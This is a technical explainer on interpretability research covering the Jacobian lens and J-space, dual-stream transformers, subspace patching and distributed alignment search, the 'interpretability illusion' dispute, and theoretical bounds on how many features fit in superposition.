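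Averaging over contexts keeps the effects that a direction has in many of them and discards those specific to one. It can also miss a direction completely. If a direction raises a token's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes the score in every context.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding at most k token directions with no negative coefficients. They usually take k to be 25 or less. They restrict the combinations because there are more token directions than stream dimensions, and in the middle layers these directions span most of the stream. If the J-space included all their combinations, nearly every activation would belong to it and the term would be useless.

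For example, three directions 120° apart in a plane span the whole plane, but with k = 1 their J-space is only three rays from the origin. With k = 2 it is the whole plane, because any point lies between two of the three directions. The size of the J-space therefore depends on k, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that their choice of k is somewhat arbitrary. They support it by checking how many token directions improve the fit to an activation more than random directions would. The median was about 25 in the middle layers.

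These 25 directions don't necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, the active directions included those for "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far had active directions at any point, and only one or two did in any single layer.

The number of token directions follows from the size of the vocabulary, whether or not a reader could recover a separate value for each token. So it is not evidence of superposition either.

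The J-space accounts for little of the activations' size. At the median number of active directions, it explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. (A component with 10% of a vector's squared length still has about 32% of its length.)

### Testing what the J-space does

To test whether this small part matters, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one token's direction for another's while the model was running. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 has to identify the animal as a spider, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

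Token directions have strong effects on the output by definition, which alone might explain why swapping them works. So Gurnee and colleagues also built a representation of the hidden intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part had only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. The rest therefore seems to affect the answer mostly through the J-space.

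Another experiment tests directly whether many components share these directions. In prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap from "France" to "China", and the model gave the capital, language and continent of China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, where the original token direction was only weakly active.

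### Which components use it

Gurnee and colleagues found similar evidence in the weights by feeding single directions into the next layer's MLP and measuring the length of its output. In the middle layers, token directions produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did. The directions that neurons in the preceding layer write to produced outputs no longer than random ones did. Part of the difference follows from the definition of a token direction, which must have a large average effect on the final stream, because some of that effect passes through the next MLP.

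Gurnee and colleagues also selected the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that most strongly copy token directions from one position to another. Removing these heads changed the model's top prediction at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads in the same layers. It had a larger effect on the contents of the J-space. In the most affected layers, 67% of the 25 strongest tokens stayed among the top 25, compared with 86% after removing random heads. They also injected a concept into the stream and asked the model whether it had noticed one. Removing the selected heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%.

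These heads relay information that is already in the J-space. It is still unclear how that information first gets there, and Gurnee and colleagues list this among their open questions.

### What is lost without it

To block the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active token directions at each position over a range of middle layers. They kept the directions for any tokens the model was about to predict, so that the test would not simply delete the answer. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summarization and factual recall fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, while performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a given text hardly dropped.

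The same information can also lie both inside and outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one made it name the language as French, and name Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The number of dimensions that hold the language of the text therefore depends on the task, and researchers who tested different tasks could reach opposite conclusions about whether these directions carry it.

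Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge most of the lens's other limits. It can identify only concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers can't tell whether the J-space is empty there or the averaging fails. Sparse-autoencoder features close to the J-space sometimes affected the next MLP more strongly than the token directions did, so the shared directions may be near the lens's directions but not identical to them. The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, but the website Neuronpedia has Jacobian lens readouts for open models, which others can use to check how far the pattern holds.

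### Building the channels in

One can also design a model to have channels, instead of looking for them in a trained model. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) replace the residual stream with two vectors. The token stream starts as the token embedding, and only attention writes to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the MLPs write to it.

The two streams are stored separately, but both have the full width, so they don't occupy separate subspaces. Each head computes its queries and keys from the sum of the two streams, and each MLP computes its input from the same sum. Only the values, the content that a head moves between positions, come from the token stream alone. So for most purposes, a component in this model still reads one vector in which all the information overlaps.

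A second restriction does create separate channels. In the main model, which has six heads and a width of 516, each head gets its own 86 coordinates. In the strictest version, called independent, each head's values and outputs stay within its coordinates, and the MLPs also process each block of 86 separately. In a milder version, called Kronecker, one block can be multiplied by a single number and added to another. The mixing matrix then has 6 × 6 = 36 entries instead of 266,256, and these entries directly show how much each head's block passes to the others.

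Kerce and Fox trained these models, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, on school materials in mathematics, science and reading:

| Attention | MLP | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker | Unrestricted | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Unrestricted | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The increase in loss from 2.42 to 2.62 raises perplexity by 22%. More than half of the increase comes from restricting the MLPs, which suggests that they benefit more than attention does from combining information across the whole width.

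The true increase in loss is probably larger, because every model in this comparison already has two streams. In a separate comparison with Kronecker attention and a larger vocabulary, a model with an ordinary single stream reached a loss of 2.58, and one with two streams reached 2.67. These models are too small, and their training text too narrow, to show whether the increase would grow or shrink in a large model.

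Kerce and Fox also removed each stream from a trained model. Setting the token stream to zero raised the loss by 36%, and setting the context stream to zero raised it by 9.5%. Replacing the token stream with random embeddings raised the loss by 28%, which they describe as worse than setting it to zero, although the increase was smaller. They take the difference between the streams as proof that the two have separate functions. But the token stream also contains the input, and a version in which attention never updated that stream reached practically the same loss, 2.66. Most of the 36% increase may therefore come from hiding the words from the model.

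## Testing by intervention whether a subspace carries the information

Deleting a direction can show that a behavior depended on it, but not what information it carried. To test that, researchers usually run the model on two prompts that differ in one property and copy the contents of a subspace from one run into the other. If the subspace carries the property, the model should now behave as if its prompt had the other value. This is subspace patching:

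x′ = x + P(x_source − x)

Here x is the activation in the run under test, x_source is the activation at the same place in the other run, and P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, P = VVᵀ. For a single unit vector v, the formula becomes x + (v·x_source − v·x)v.

With x = (1, 2), x_source = (5, 4) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the reading along v is 2.2 for x and 6.2 for x_source. The patch therefore adds 4v to x, which gives (3.4, 5.2). The new reading along v is 6.2, and the reading along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still −0.4.

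### Sufficient and necessary

A successful patch shows that the subspace is sufficient to change the behavior, but not that it is necessary. To test necessity, you can patch everything except the subspace, using I − P in place of P, and check that the behavior stays the same. You can also delete the subspace, replacing x with x − Px, and check that the behavior fails.

When a model stores the same information along more than one direction, a direction can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a model writes 1 along each of two perpendicular directions for a plural subject and 0 along both for a singular subject. If a later head produces a plural verb whenever the two values sum to more than 0.5, patching either direction from a plural sentence into a singular one makes the verb plural, so each direction is sufficient. Deleting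 either direction from a plural sentence leaves a sum of 1, which still produces a plural verb, so neither is necessary. If the threshold is 1.5 instead, a sum of 1 is too small to produce a plural verb, so each direction is necessary but not sufficient.

### Learning the subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to learn a subspace to test by patching. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the central step as rotating both activations, swapping the coordinates that belong to the subspace, rotating back, and running the rest of the model. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until the model's outputs match what the hypothesis predicts for the swapped variable.

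Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, applied DAS to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to find a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. Using several hundred pairs of prompts, they trained the direction to raise the score of the name that would be correct if the position came from the other prompt. They then tested it with names, objects, places and a sentence template not used in training. Keeping the training and test data separate matters because directions trained on only two names did noticeably worse on new ones.

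The experimenter also has to choose the number of dimensions, k. When k equals the full width, the patch replaces the whole activation, so the result can't show where in it the information lies. At smaller k, patching a larger subspace usually has a larger effect. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared subspaces of 64 to 2,048 dimensions in Llama-3.1 70B, using a statistical method instead of DAS to find them. The effects grew with k and stayed larger than those of random subspaces of the same size. A permutation test selected 1,180 dimensions, and keeping only about that many preserved nearly normal performance in most layers. Dimensions beyond these still helped, but their information was less consistent between contexts.

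So "the dimension of the variable" is one point on a curve of effect against k, and a result is easier to judge if it gives the effect at several values of k. The variant Boundless DAS learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation, but the size it learns still depends on the training objective.

### How a patch can succeed for the wrong reason

Patching along a direction v changes the output only if the two prompts' activations differ along v and later components respond to changes along v. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can meet these two conditions for unrelated reasons.

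Imagine an activation with two coordinates. Coordinate a is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but nothing reads it. Coordinate b is 0 for every real sentence, but a later head reads it and would produce a plural verb if it rose to 1. Now patch from a plural sentence, (1, 0), into a singular one, (−1, 0):

| Subspace patched | Activation afterwards | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | singular |
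| b | (−1, 0) | singular |
| a and b together | (1, 0) | singular |
| The diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | plural |

The two activations differ by (2, 0), and projecting that difference onto the diagonal gives (1, 1). The patch therefore moves *b* by 1 and changes the verb, even though the activations differ only in *a*, which has no effect on the verb. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like *a* "causally disconnected" and one like *b*, which never differs between the activations, "dormant". They call the result an "interpretability illusion" because the patch wrongly suggests that the model uses the diagonal to pass on the subject's number.

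If the direction makes an angle α with a, the patch changes b by 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°. Gradient descent therefore tends toward the equal mix unless it finds a better direction.

A milder version of the problem affects directions that do carry the information. Let δ be the difference between the two activations, and suppose that a later component takes the dot product of the activation with a vector r. Patching the whole activation changes this dot product by δ·r. Patching along a single direction increases it most when that direction bisects the angle between δ and r. The change is then (|δ||r| + δ·r)/2, which is never less than δ·r. With δ = (2, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), patching the whole activation changes the dot product by 1.2, and patching along the best direction changes it by 1.6. Patching a learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole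 activation, and the extra effect does not occur when the model runs on real inputs.

### The illusion in GPT-2

To look for a real example, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the neurons of layer 8's MLP. This MLP lies between the inhibition heads, which write the position signal, and the mover heads, which read it, but earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output.

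For comparison, they trained a second direction in the residual stream after layer 8. They split each direction into a part that later weights can read and a part that they can't, then patched along the readable part alone. In the stream, the readable part lies in the 192 dimensions that feed the queries of three mover heads. As with the inhibition channel, they measured how far the patch shrank the gap between the two names' scores and how often the prediction switched.

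| Patch | Logit-difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(The 111.5% that Merullo and colleagues quoted for comparison belongs to a third direction, which is the gradient of the mover heads' attention and involved no training. Their baseline of −8% is the whole-MLP patch.)

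The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the example. Patching the whole MLP slightly helps the correct name, but patching only this direction hurts it. Removing the direction's unreadable part eliminates most of the effect. The direction's two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the predicted equal mix. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect depends more on where the MLP is than on what it has learned.

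The stream direction passed the same test, and two further checks support it. Its cosine similarity with the gradient direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The inhibition heads were the only heads whose output along the stream direction differed between the two name orders. The direction scored higher than the whole stream, so a little of its score may come from the excess that a learned direction can gain.

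A larger subspace doesn't avoid the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP gave a decrease of 62% and an accuracy of 13%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of the 100 directions into a readable and an unreadable part and patched all 200 parts together, which corresponds to patching a and b together in the example. This gave a decrease of 17% and an accuracy of 2%.

Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, patching one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again the effect disappeared without the direction's unreadable part, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. The method ROME edits a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. They showed that in layers 20 to 35 such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction,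 which also fails without the unreadable part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Other researchers had already noticed that ROME works in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard the effects as facts about distributed representations. They argue that activations generally vary along some directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction may have a component that those weights ignore.

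Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The third value carries the signal, but the readable part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), is only (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they used that vector to patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the true direction would count as an illusion.

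The calculation is flawed because projecting onto a direction requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. After rescaling, the patch gives the full 5. (Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales, but they expect this to make the discrepancy larger.) Even with this correction, the test can't distinguish the two directions in the small network, because the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5. The network's single output depends on only one direction, so the part of either vector that affects the output lies along the same line. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, and the test can distinguish the directions there.

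Wu and colleagues' objection to the measurements is stronger. The MLP direction changed the prediction in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own work on a larger model, accuracies of around 85% are common. They also point out that the logit-difference measure can be misleading. If a model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the measure falls by about 50% although the probability has hardly changed.

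In this task, however, GPT-2 strongly favors the correct name. The average gap of 3.5 makes it about 33 times as likely as the other name. Shrinking that gap by 46.7% reduces the ratio to about 6.5, a large change even though the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal, so we shouldn't expect any single component to reverse the prediction. Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this. Directions trained on single heads of layer 8 had an accuracy of 0%, even for inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. When several components contribute to the prediction, an accuracy near zero can't show that one of them is irrelevant.

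Wu and colleagues are right about the experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction could succeed just by making the model return the other prompt's answer. That success isn't evidence about how the model stores locations. DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones, as both groups did for name position.

### Where the dispute stands

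The two groups mostly agree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues also found a direction in the stream after layer 8, with an accuracy of 70%, and almost nothing in the MLP. They disagree about whether a patch that activates a dormant route reveals something about the model. Such a patch is enough to show that the direction can control the output, but showing that the model normally uses the direction requires a patch that works while keeping activations where real inputs put them.

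Calling the MLP direction illusory assumes that the boundaries between a transformer's components are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues concede that one can rotate the hidden layer of the small network so that the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal. In a transformer, the same rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. They defend keeping the components separate because researchers have observed attention heads and MLPs doing different jobs.

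Later work has moved toward the stricter requirement. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) counts any variation along a dormant direction as a divergent representation, and proposes training the patching method to limit this variation. Replacing the rotation with a more flexible function makes the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes methods that use any invertible function. Under certain assumptions, according to *Addressing divergent representations*, a powerful enough nonlinear function may be able to match a network to any algorithm, so a match would be little evidence of how the network works.

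### Seventy dimensions for a task

In-context learning means inferring a task from examples in the prompt, and the task is a variable with many more possible values than name position. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for this variable in Llama-3-8B. They used 34 relations, such as country to capital, with 12 examples in each prompt and 90 test questions per relation. They also made a corrupted version of each prompt that kept the format but broke the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers.

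They found the subspace without gradient descent:

1. Collect the stream after layer 30, at the last token, for the intact prompts. This gives a matrix H with one row per prompt.
2. Build a matrix Y whose rows are the unembedding vectors of the correct answers' first tokens.
3. Compute HᵀY/n, which measures how each direction of the stream varies together with the answer.
4. Apply singular value decomposition and keep the strongest directions on the stream side until they hold 98% of the squared singular values.

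This left 73 of 4,096 dimensions, and between 61 and 74 when they varied the amount of data and the number of examples. They then patched from the intact prompt into the corrupted prompt for the same question:

| Patch | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | |
| The 73 dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole stream | 65.5% | 98.1% |
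| Intact prompt | 66.0% | 100% |

A second experiment tested whether patching the learned subspace could replace one relation with another. The patch produced the other relation's answer in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one fitted to unrelated relations. Without any patch, 2.5% of answers matched the other relation's. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results with 45 of 3,584 dimensions, which restored 83.7% of the gap.

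These controls show that the choice of subspace matters, but not what the subspace contains. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so after layer 30 it has nearly finished computing its answer. The intact and corrupted prompts use the same question, so the intact prompt's activation may already contain the answer. Tang and colleagues also fitted the subspace to the answers' unembedding vectors. Copying "Paris" into the corrupted run would restore the accuracy whether or not the 73 dimensions hold the relation "capital of".

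Two details fit this reading. Giving each of 34 relations its own direction would take only 34 dimensions, fewer than half of the 73. In the middle layers, replacing the whole stream could already switch the relation but replacing the subspace could not, so the model seems to represent the relation at those layers in a form this method misses. A more decisive test would be to patch the subspace from a prompt with the same relation but a different subject. If the subspace holds the relation, a question about Japan's capital should still get "Tokyo" when the patch comes from a question about France's capital.

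Dimensions outside the 73 also help. In another test, Tang and colleagues took the change that examples would have caused and added it to a prompt without examples. When they added only the part of that change outside the subspace, accuracy rose from 39% with one example to 58% with 12, compared with about 66% for the part inside it and 75% for the full model. They therefore call the subspace a dominant but not exclusive carrier of the task information.

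Their evidence for necessity comes from adding noise about twice as long as the activation. This noise lowered accuracy to just over 20% when it lay inside the subspace, but left it at about two thirds when it lay outside. However, noise of the same length is about 7.4 times as strong per direction when it is spread over the subspace's 73 dimensions instead of the other 4,023, so some of the difference would appear for any small subspace that later layers read.

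### A variable that outgrew one direction

Intervening on one learned direction for name position in GPT-2's residual stream switched 74.8% of predictions. When Makelov and colleagues allowed 100 dimensions, the figure rose to 89%, even though name position seems ideal for a single dimension because it has only two values when there are two names.

This could mean that the position signal uses more than one direction, perhaps because different mover heads read different ones, or that learning 100 directions gives the optimization more ways to exploit the patch. The logit difference decreased by 190%, far more than the 123.6% for the whole stream, which suggests that such exploitation explains at least some of the improvement. Splitting the directions according to what mover head 9.9 can read left the accuracy at 86%, so the subspace doesn't depend on combining what that head can read with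 what it can't. The split can't detect a similar combination among the directions that the head does read.

Testing position with more values gives clearer evidence that it needs more dimensions. One direction described position well for two names but poorly for Merullo and colleagues' longer lists of objects. A finding that one direction is enough has therefore been shown only for the values in the prompts, and it's worth repeating the test with more values.

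### Controls

Before accepting that a subspace carries a variable, compare it with the following:

1. Random subspaces of equal dimension. Use at least 100, so that you can see how often chance does as well. If gradient descent found the subspace, random ones are too easy to beat. A fairer control repeats the search where it should fail, as Makelov and colleagues did with random MLP weights.

2. Subspaces of equal variance. Measure the share of the squared difference between the two activations that lies in the subspace, |Pδ|²/|δ|². A random 73-dimensional subspace of Llama's stream holds about 1.8% of it. If the learned one held 20%, a random subspace would need about 819 dimensions to change the activation as much. Also try the strongest principal components, which in two of the models in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* mattered more for induction than the chosen pair did.

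3. The whole activation. If patching all of it does nothing while patching one direction in it works, suspect a dormant route. If the direction merely does better than the whole, remove the part that later weights can't read and measure again. Makelov and colleagues recommend testing in the residual stream, which earlier layers can't bypass.

4. Unrelated text. Patch the subspace between ordinary passages that don't involve the variable, or delete it, and record the rise in loss. A subspace that also disrupts grammar or topic holds more than the variable, or the intervention is damaging the model in general.

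5. Copies elsewhere. Search again in the remaining dimensions, in other layers and at other token positions. For name position, Wu and colleagues trained a direction across all 16 earlier tokens at layer 7 and reached an accuracy of only 3%, which makes a copy there unlikely. If a second subspace does work, delete both together, because deleting either alone may have no effect.

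## Calculating how many features fit into a subspace

A subspace that carries one variable may have room for many other features. The number that fit depends mainly on how many are active at once, because each active feature interferes with reading the others.

Suppose a subspace of r dimensions holds many features, each along its own random unit vector, and k of them are active with value 1. The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives an estimate of that feature's value. An active feature contributes exactly 1 to its own estimate. Each of the other k − 1 active features adds the dot product of two random unit vectors, which has mean 0 and variance 1/r. These variances add, so the error has a standard deviation of √((k − 1)/r). For an inactive feature, all k active features interfere, so the standard deviation is √(k/r).

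With 1,000 features, of which five are active, and a reader that counts a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5:

| Dimensions | Error, active feature | Error, inactive feature | False alarms per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.29 | about 350 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.28 | about 37 |
| 768 | 0.07 | 0.08 | practically none |
| 4,096 | 0.03 | 0.03 | practically none |

In three dimensions, the typical error is larger than the signal. One head of GPT-2 small can write to at most 64 dimensions. With that many, the reader detects each active feature about 98% of the time but also falsely detects 37 absent ones. A narrow channel can therefore hold many features only if very few are active at once.

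In the extreme case, only one feature is active. Its reading is 1 and all others are lower, so the largest reading identifies it even among thousands of features in three dimensions. Precision is then the only limit, as with the pointer in the Laundry List task. Adding a second active feature introduces errors of 0.58 and 0.82.

Features outside the channel also add error to readings in it if their directions extend into it. In a stream of 768 dimensions, 100 other active features with random directions add an error of about 0.36 to every reading in the channel, no matter how few features the channel itself carries. A narrow channel therefore works only if most other features have little or no component in it.

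### Guarantees for every combination

A standard deviation describes typical inputs, but Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask what it takes to rule out large errors altogether. They separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation is the toy model's assumption that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that you can read back each feature's value with one dot product.

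Take m features, of which at most k are active, with values between −1 and 1. Every reading must be within ε of the true value for every possible combination. The number of dimensions this takes depends on the decoder:

- With a nonlinear decoder, a number of order k log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.
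- With one dot product per feature, a number of order k² log m is enough, and at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

"Order" means up to a constant factor. In both cases m appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The required number of dimensions rises much faster with k, the number of features active at once. Doubling k roughly doubles the dimensions needed for a nonlinear decoder and nearly quadruples them for a linear one.

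Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m dimensions are enough by giving each feature a direction with random coordinates of ±1/√d and using the same vector to read it. With enough dimensions, every pair of directions has a dot product below ε/k in absolute value. At most k features interfere, so the error stays below ε even if all the interference has the same sign. Typical dot products are about 1/√d in size, so getting them below ε/k requires d proportional to k²/ε². The log m factor comes from requiring this for all pairs at once.

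The lower bound is harder because it has to cover every possible choice of directions and readers. The dot products of all m readers with all m directions form a matrix whose diagonal entries are close to 1 and whose rank is at most d. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix like this needs a high rank if all its other entries are small. So if d is too low, any large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of links in a network where every large enough group of points contains a linked pair. Here it implies that some feature gets this much interference from at least 2k others. At least k of those push its reading the same way. An input with only k of these active produces an error above ε, which contradicts the guarantee.

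### Guarantees for most combinations

That input might never occur in real text. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less. Fix any set of k active features, then draw all the directions at random. Without noise, all m readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ)/ε²

The required dimension grows with k instead of k² because random errors partly cancel. Their sum grows like √k, so the overlaps can be as large as about ε/√k.

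For 10,000 features, an error below 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the two guarantees need very different widths. The first column uses the constants in Garg and colleagues' proof, which give 4k² ln(m)/ε²:

| Active features | Enough for every combination | Enough for a given combination, 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 120 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 580 |
| 20 | 59,000 | 2,300 |
| 50 | 370,000 | 5,800 |

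The widths in both columns are sufficient, but smaller widths might also work. We can't use the lower bound to calculate how much smaller they could be, because its constant is unspecified.

Vompa's formula can also be solved for the number of features that fit in a fixed width. With 768 dimensions and the same tolerances, it guarantees about 1.1 million features if five are active, 74 if ten are active, and none if 20 are. The logarithm of the number of features is proportional to d/k, and *The Ball and the Box* (2026) finds the same dependence. A small error in k therefore changes the answer by orders of magnitude, so a capacity figure is close to meaningless unless the value of k is given.

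Features can still be readable when the result is "None". In an earlier example, a threshold reader recovered 5,000 features, with 20 active, at a mean squared error of only 2% of their variance. That example falls outside this guarantee because the guarantee requires all 5,000 readings to be right at once, while the average error can stay low despite an occasional false alarm.

A larger worry is that Vompa's probability includes the random draw of the directions, while a trained model has one fixed set of directions, and which features occur together depends on the language. Interference between features that often co-occur could be far worse than chance, or it could even help if the model arranges correlated features to reinforce each other. Vompa's simulations, with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, agree with the theory, but they also use random directions. Vompa says it is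 unknown how much language models rely on this kind of access.

### Directions and probes

It's natural to assume that features must have nearly perpendicular directions to be readable. That is true only if each reader uses its feature's own direction. In general, a feature i has a direction aᵢ, along which the model writes it, and a probe bᵢ, the vector that reads it. The reading is

bᵢ · activation = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over the other features

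where z stands for the features' values. The interference depends on the dot products between probe i and the *other* features' directions. The dot products between the directions themselves don't appear.

The two earlier features, which lie 60° apart along (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), show the difference. The probe (1, −0.58) gives 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second. Because it is perpendicular to the second direction, it reads the first feature without interference.

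Garg and colleagues give an extreme example of this. They start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors a*, b*, c₁, c₂ and so on. Each feature's direction is cᵢ + 3a*, and its probe is cᵢ + 3b*. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and each direction has a similarity of only 0.1 with its own probe. The readings still work because every probe is nearly perpendicular to every other feature's direction.

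This trick makes small overlaps between the original vectors count several times, and it raises the number of dimensions in the proof by a factor of 256. It also requires long vectors, because if all directions and probes have lengths near 1 and the error is small, each probe has to point almost along its own feature's direction, and different features have to be nearly perpendicular.

So to tell whether two feature directions in a real model interfere, you need to know which parts of the model read them, not just that their cosine similarity is high.

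### How much the decoder matters

In the example from Shi and colleagues where two on-off features share one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, because both contribute equally to the variance of h. The ReLU decoder's score depends on how often both are active. If each is active with probability p, independently, this happens with probability p². Dividing by the variance of a feature, p(1 − p), gives

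R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.75 when each feature is active 20% of the time and 0.99 when each is active 1% of the time, so recovery becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer. At p = 1/3 the ReLU decoder only matches the linear one, and at higher p it's worse.

A result from Garg and colleagues seems to contradict this. They show that, for features that are either on or off, adding a bias and an increasing activation function to a dot product doesn't improve the worst-case growth with k. This is because such a function never reverses the order of two readings. If the output is higher whenever the feature is on, the dot product was too, so a threshold on the dot product would already have separated the two cases.

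The two results use different measures. In the one-dimensional example, a threshold on h also identifies the active feature, as long as at most one is active. The ReLU helps because it removes spurious negative readings, which add to the average squared error. It can't recover the features when both are active.

Reaching the k log(m/k) scale requires a decoder that uses all the features together. The standard one, basis pursuit, chooses the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values from all the sets that reproduce the activation exactly. For example, three features in a plane might have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with only the third active, at value 1. The dot products of the activation with these directions are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so all three features appear active. Two of the sets that reproduce the activation are the third feature alone, with a sum of 1,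 and the first two features at 0.6 and 0.8, with a sum of 1.4. Basis pursuit chooses the third feature alone, which recovers the original feature values exactly.

(It would pick the same answer if the first two features really had been active at 0.6 and 0.8. Two dimensions are too few to rule that out.)

Whether even an unlimited decoder can recover the features depends on how the model arranged their directions. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 together could produce the same activation as feature 2 alone. The compressed-sensing guarantee therefore requires directions that nearly preserve the length of every sparse combination of feature values. Random directions meet this requirement in enough dimensions, but nobody has established that a trained model's feature directions do.

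A single neuron or attention head in a transformer reads by dot products, so one step is limited to linear access. Successive layers could refine their estimates, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoders of this type. A model that decoded this way could pack features more densely than any linear probe can read, but transformers have not been shown to do this.

### Storing features and computing with them

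The bounds so far apply to features already in the stream. A model also has to compute new features from old ones, which needs far more room.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks whose inputs and outputs are both in superposition. The tasks include outputting m on-off features in a prescribed order and computing a prescribed list of pairwise ANDs, such as "French and a question". When only a fixed number of features are active at once, storing m features takes on the order of log m neurons, but computing m outputs takes at least on the order of √(m log m). A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although it could store exponentially many.

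Counting bits gives a lower bound on the number of parameters. There are m! ways to order m outputs, and a network architecture that can produce any of them needs different parameter values for each. Specifying one ordering takes log₂(m!) bits, roughly m log₂ m. A matrix between two layers of n neurons has n² entries, so with a fixed number of bits per entry, n² must be at least on the order of m log m. A single 768 × 768 matrix with 16 bits per entry holds 9.4 million bits, enough to specify an ordering of about 540,000 outputs.

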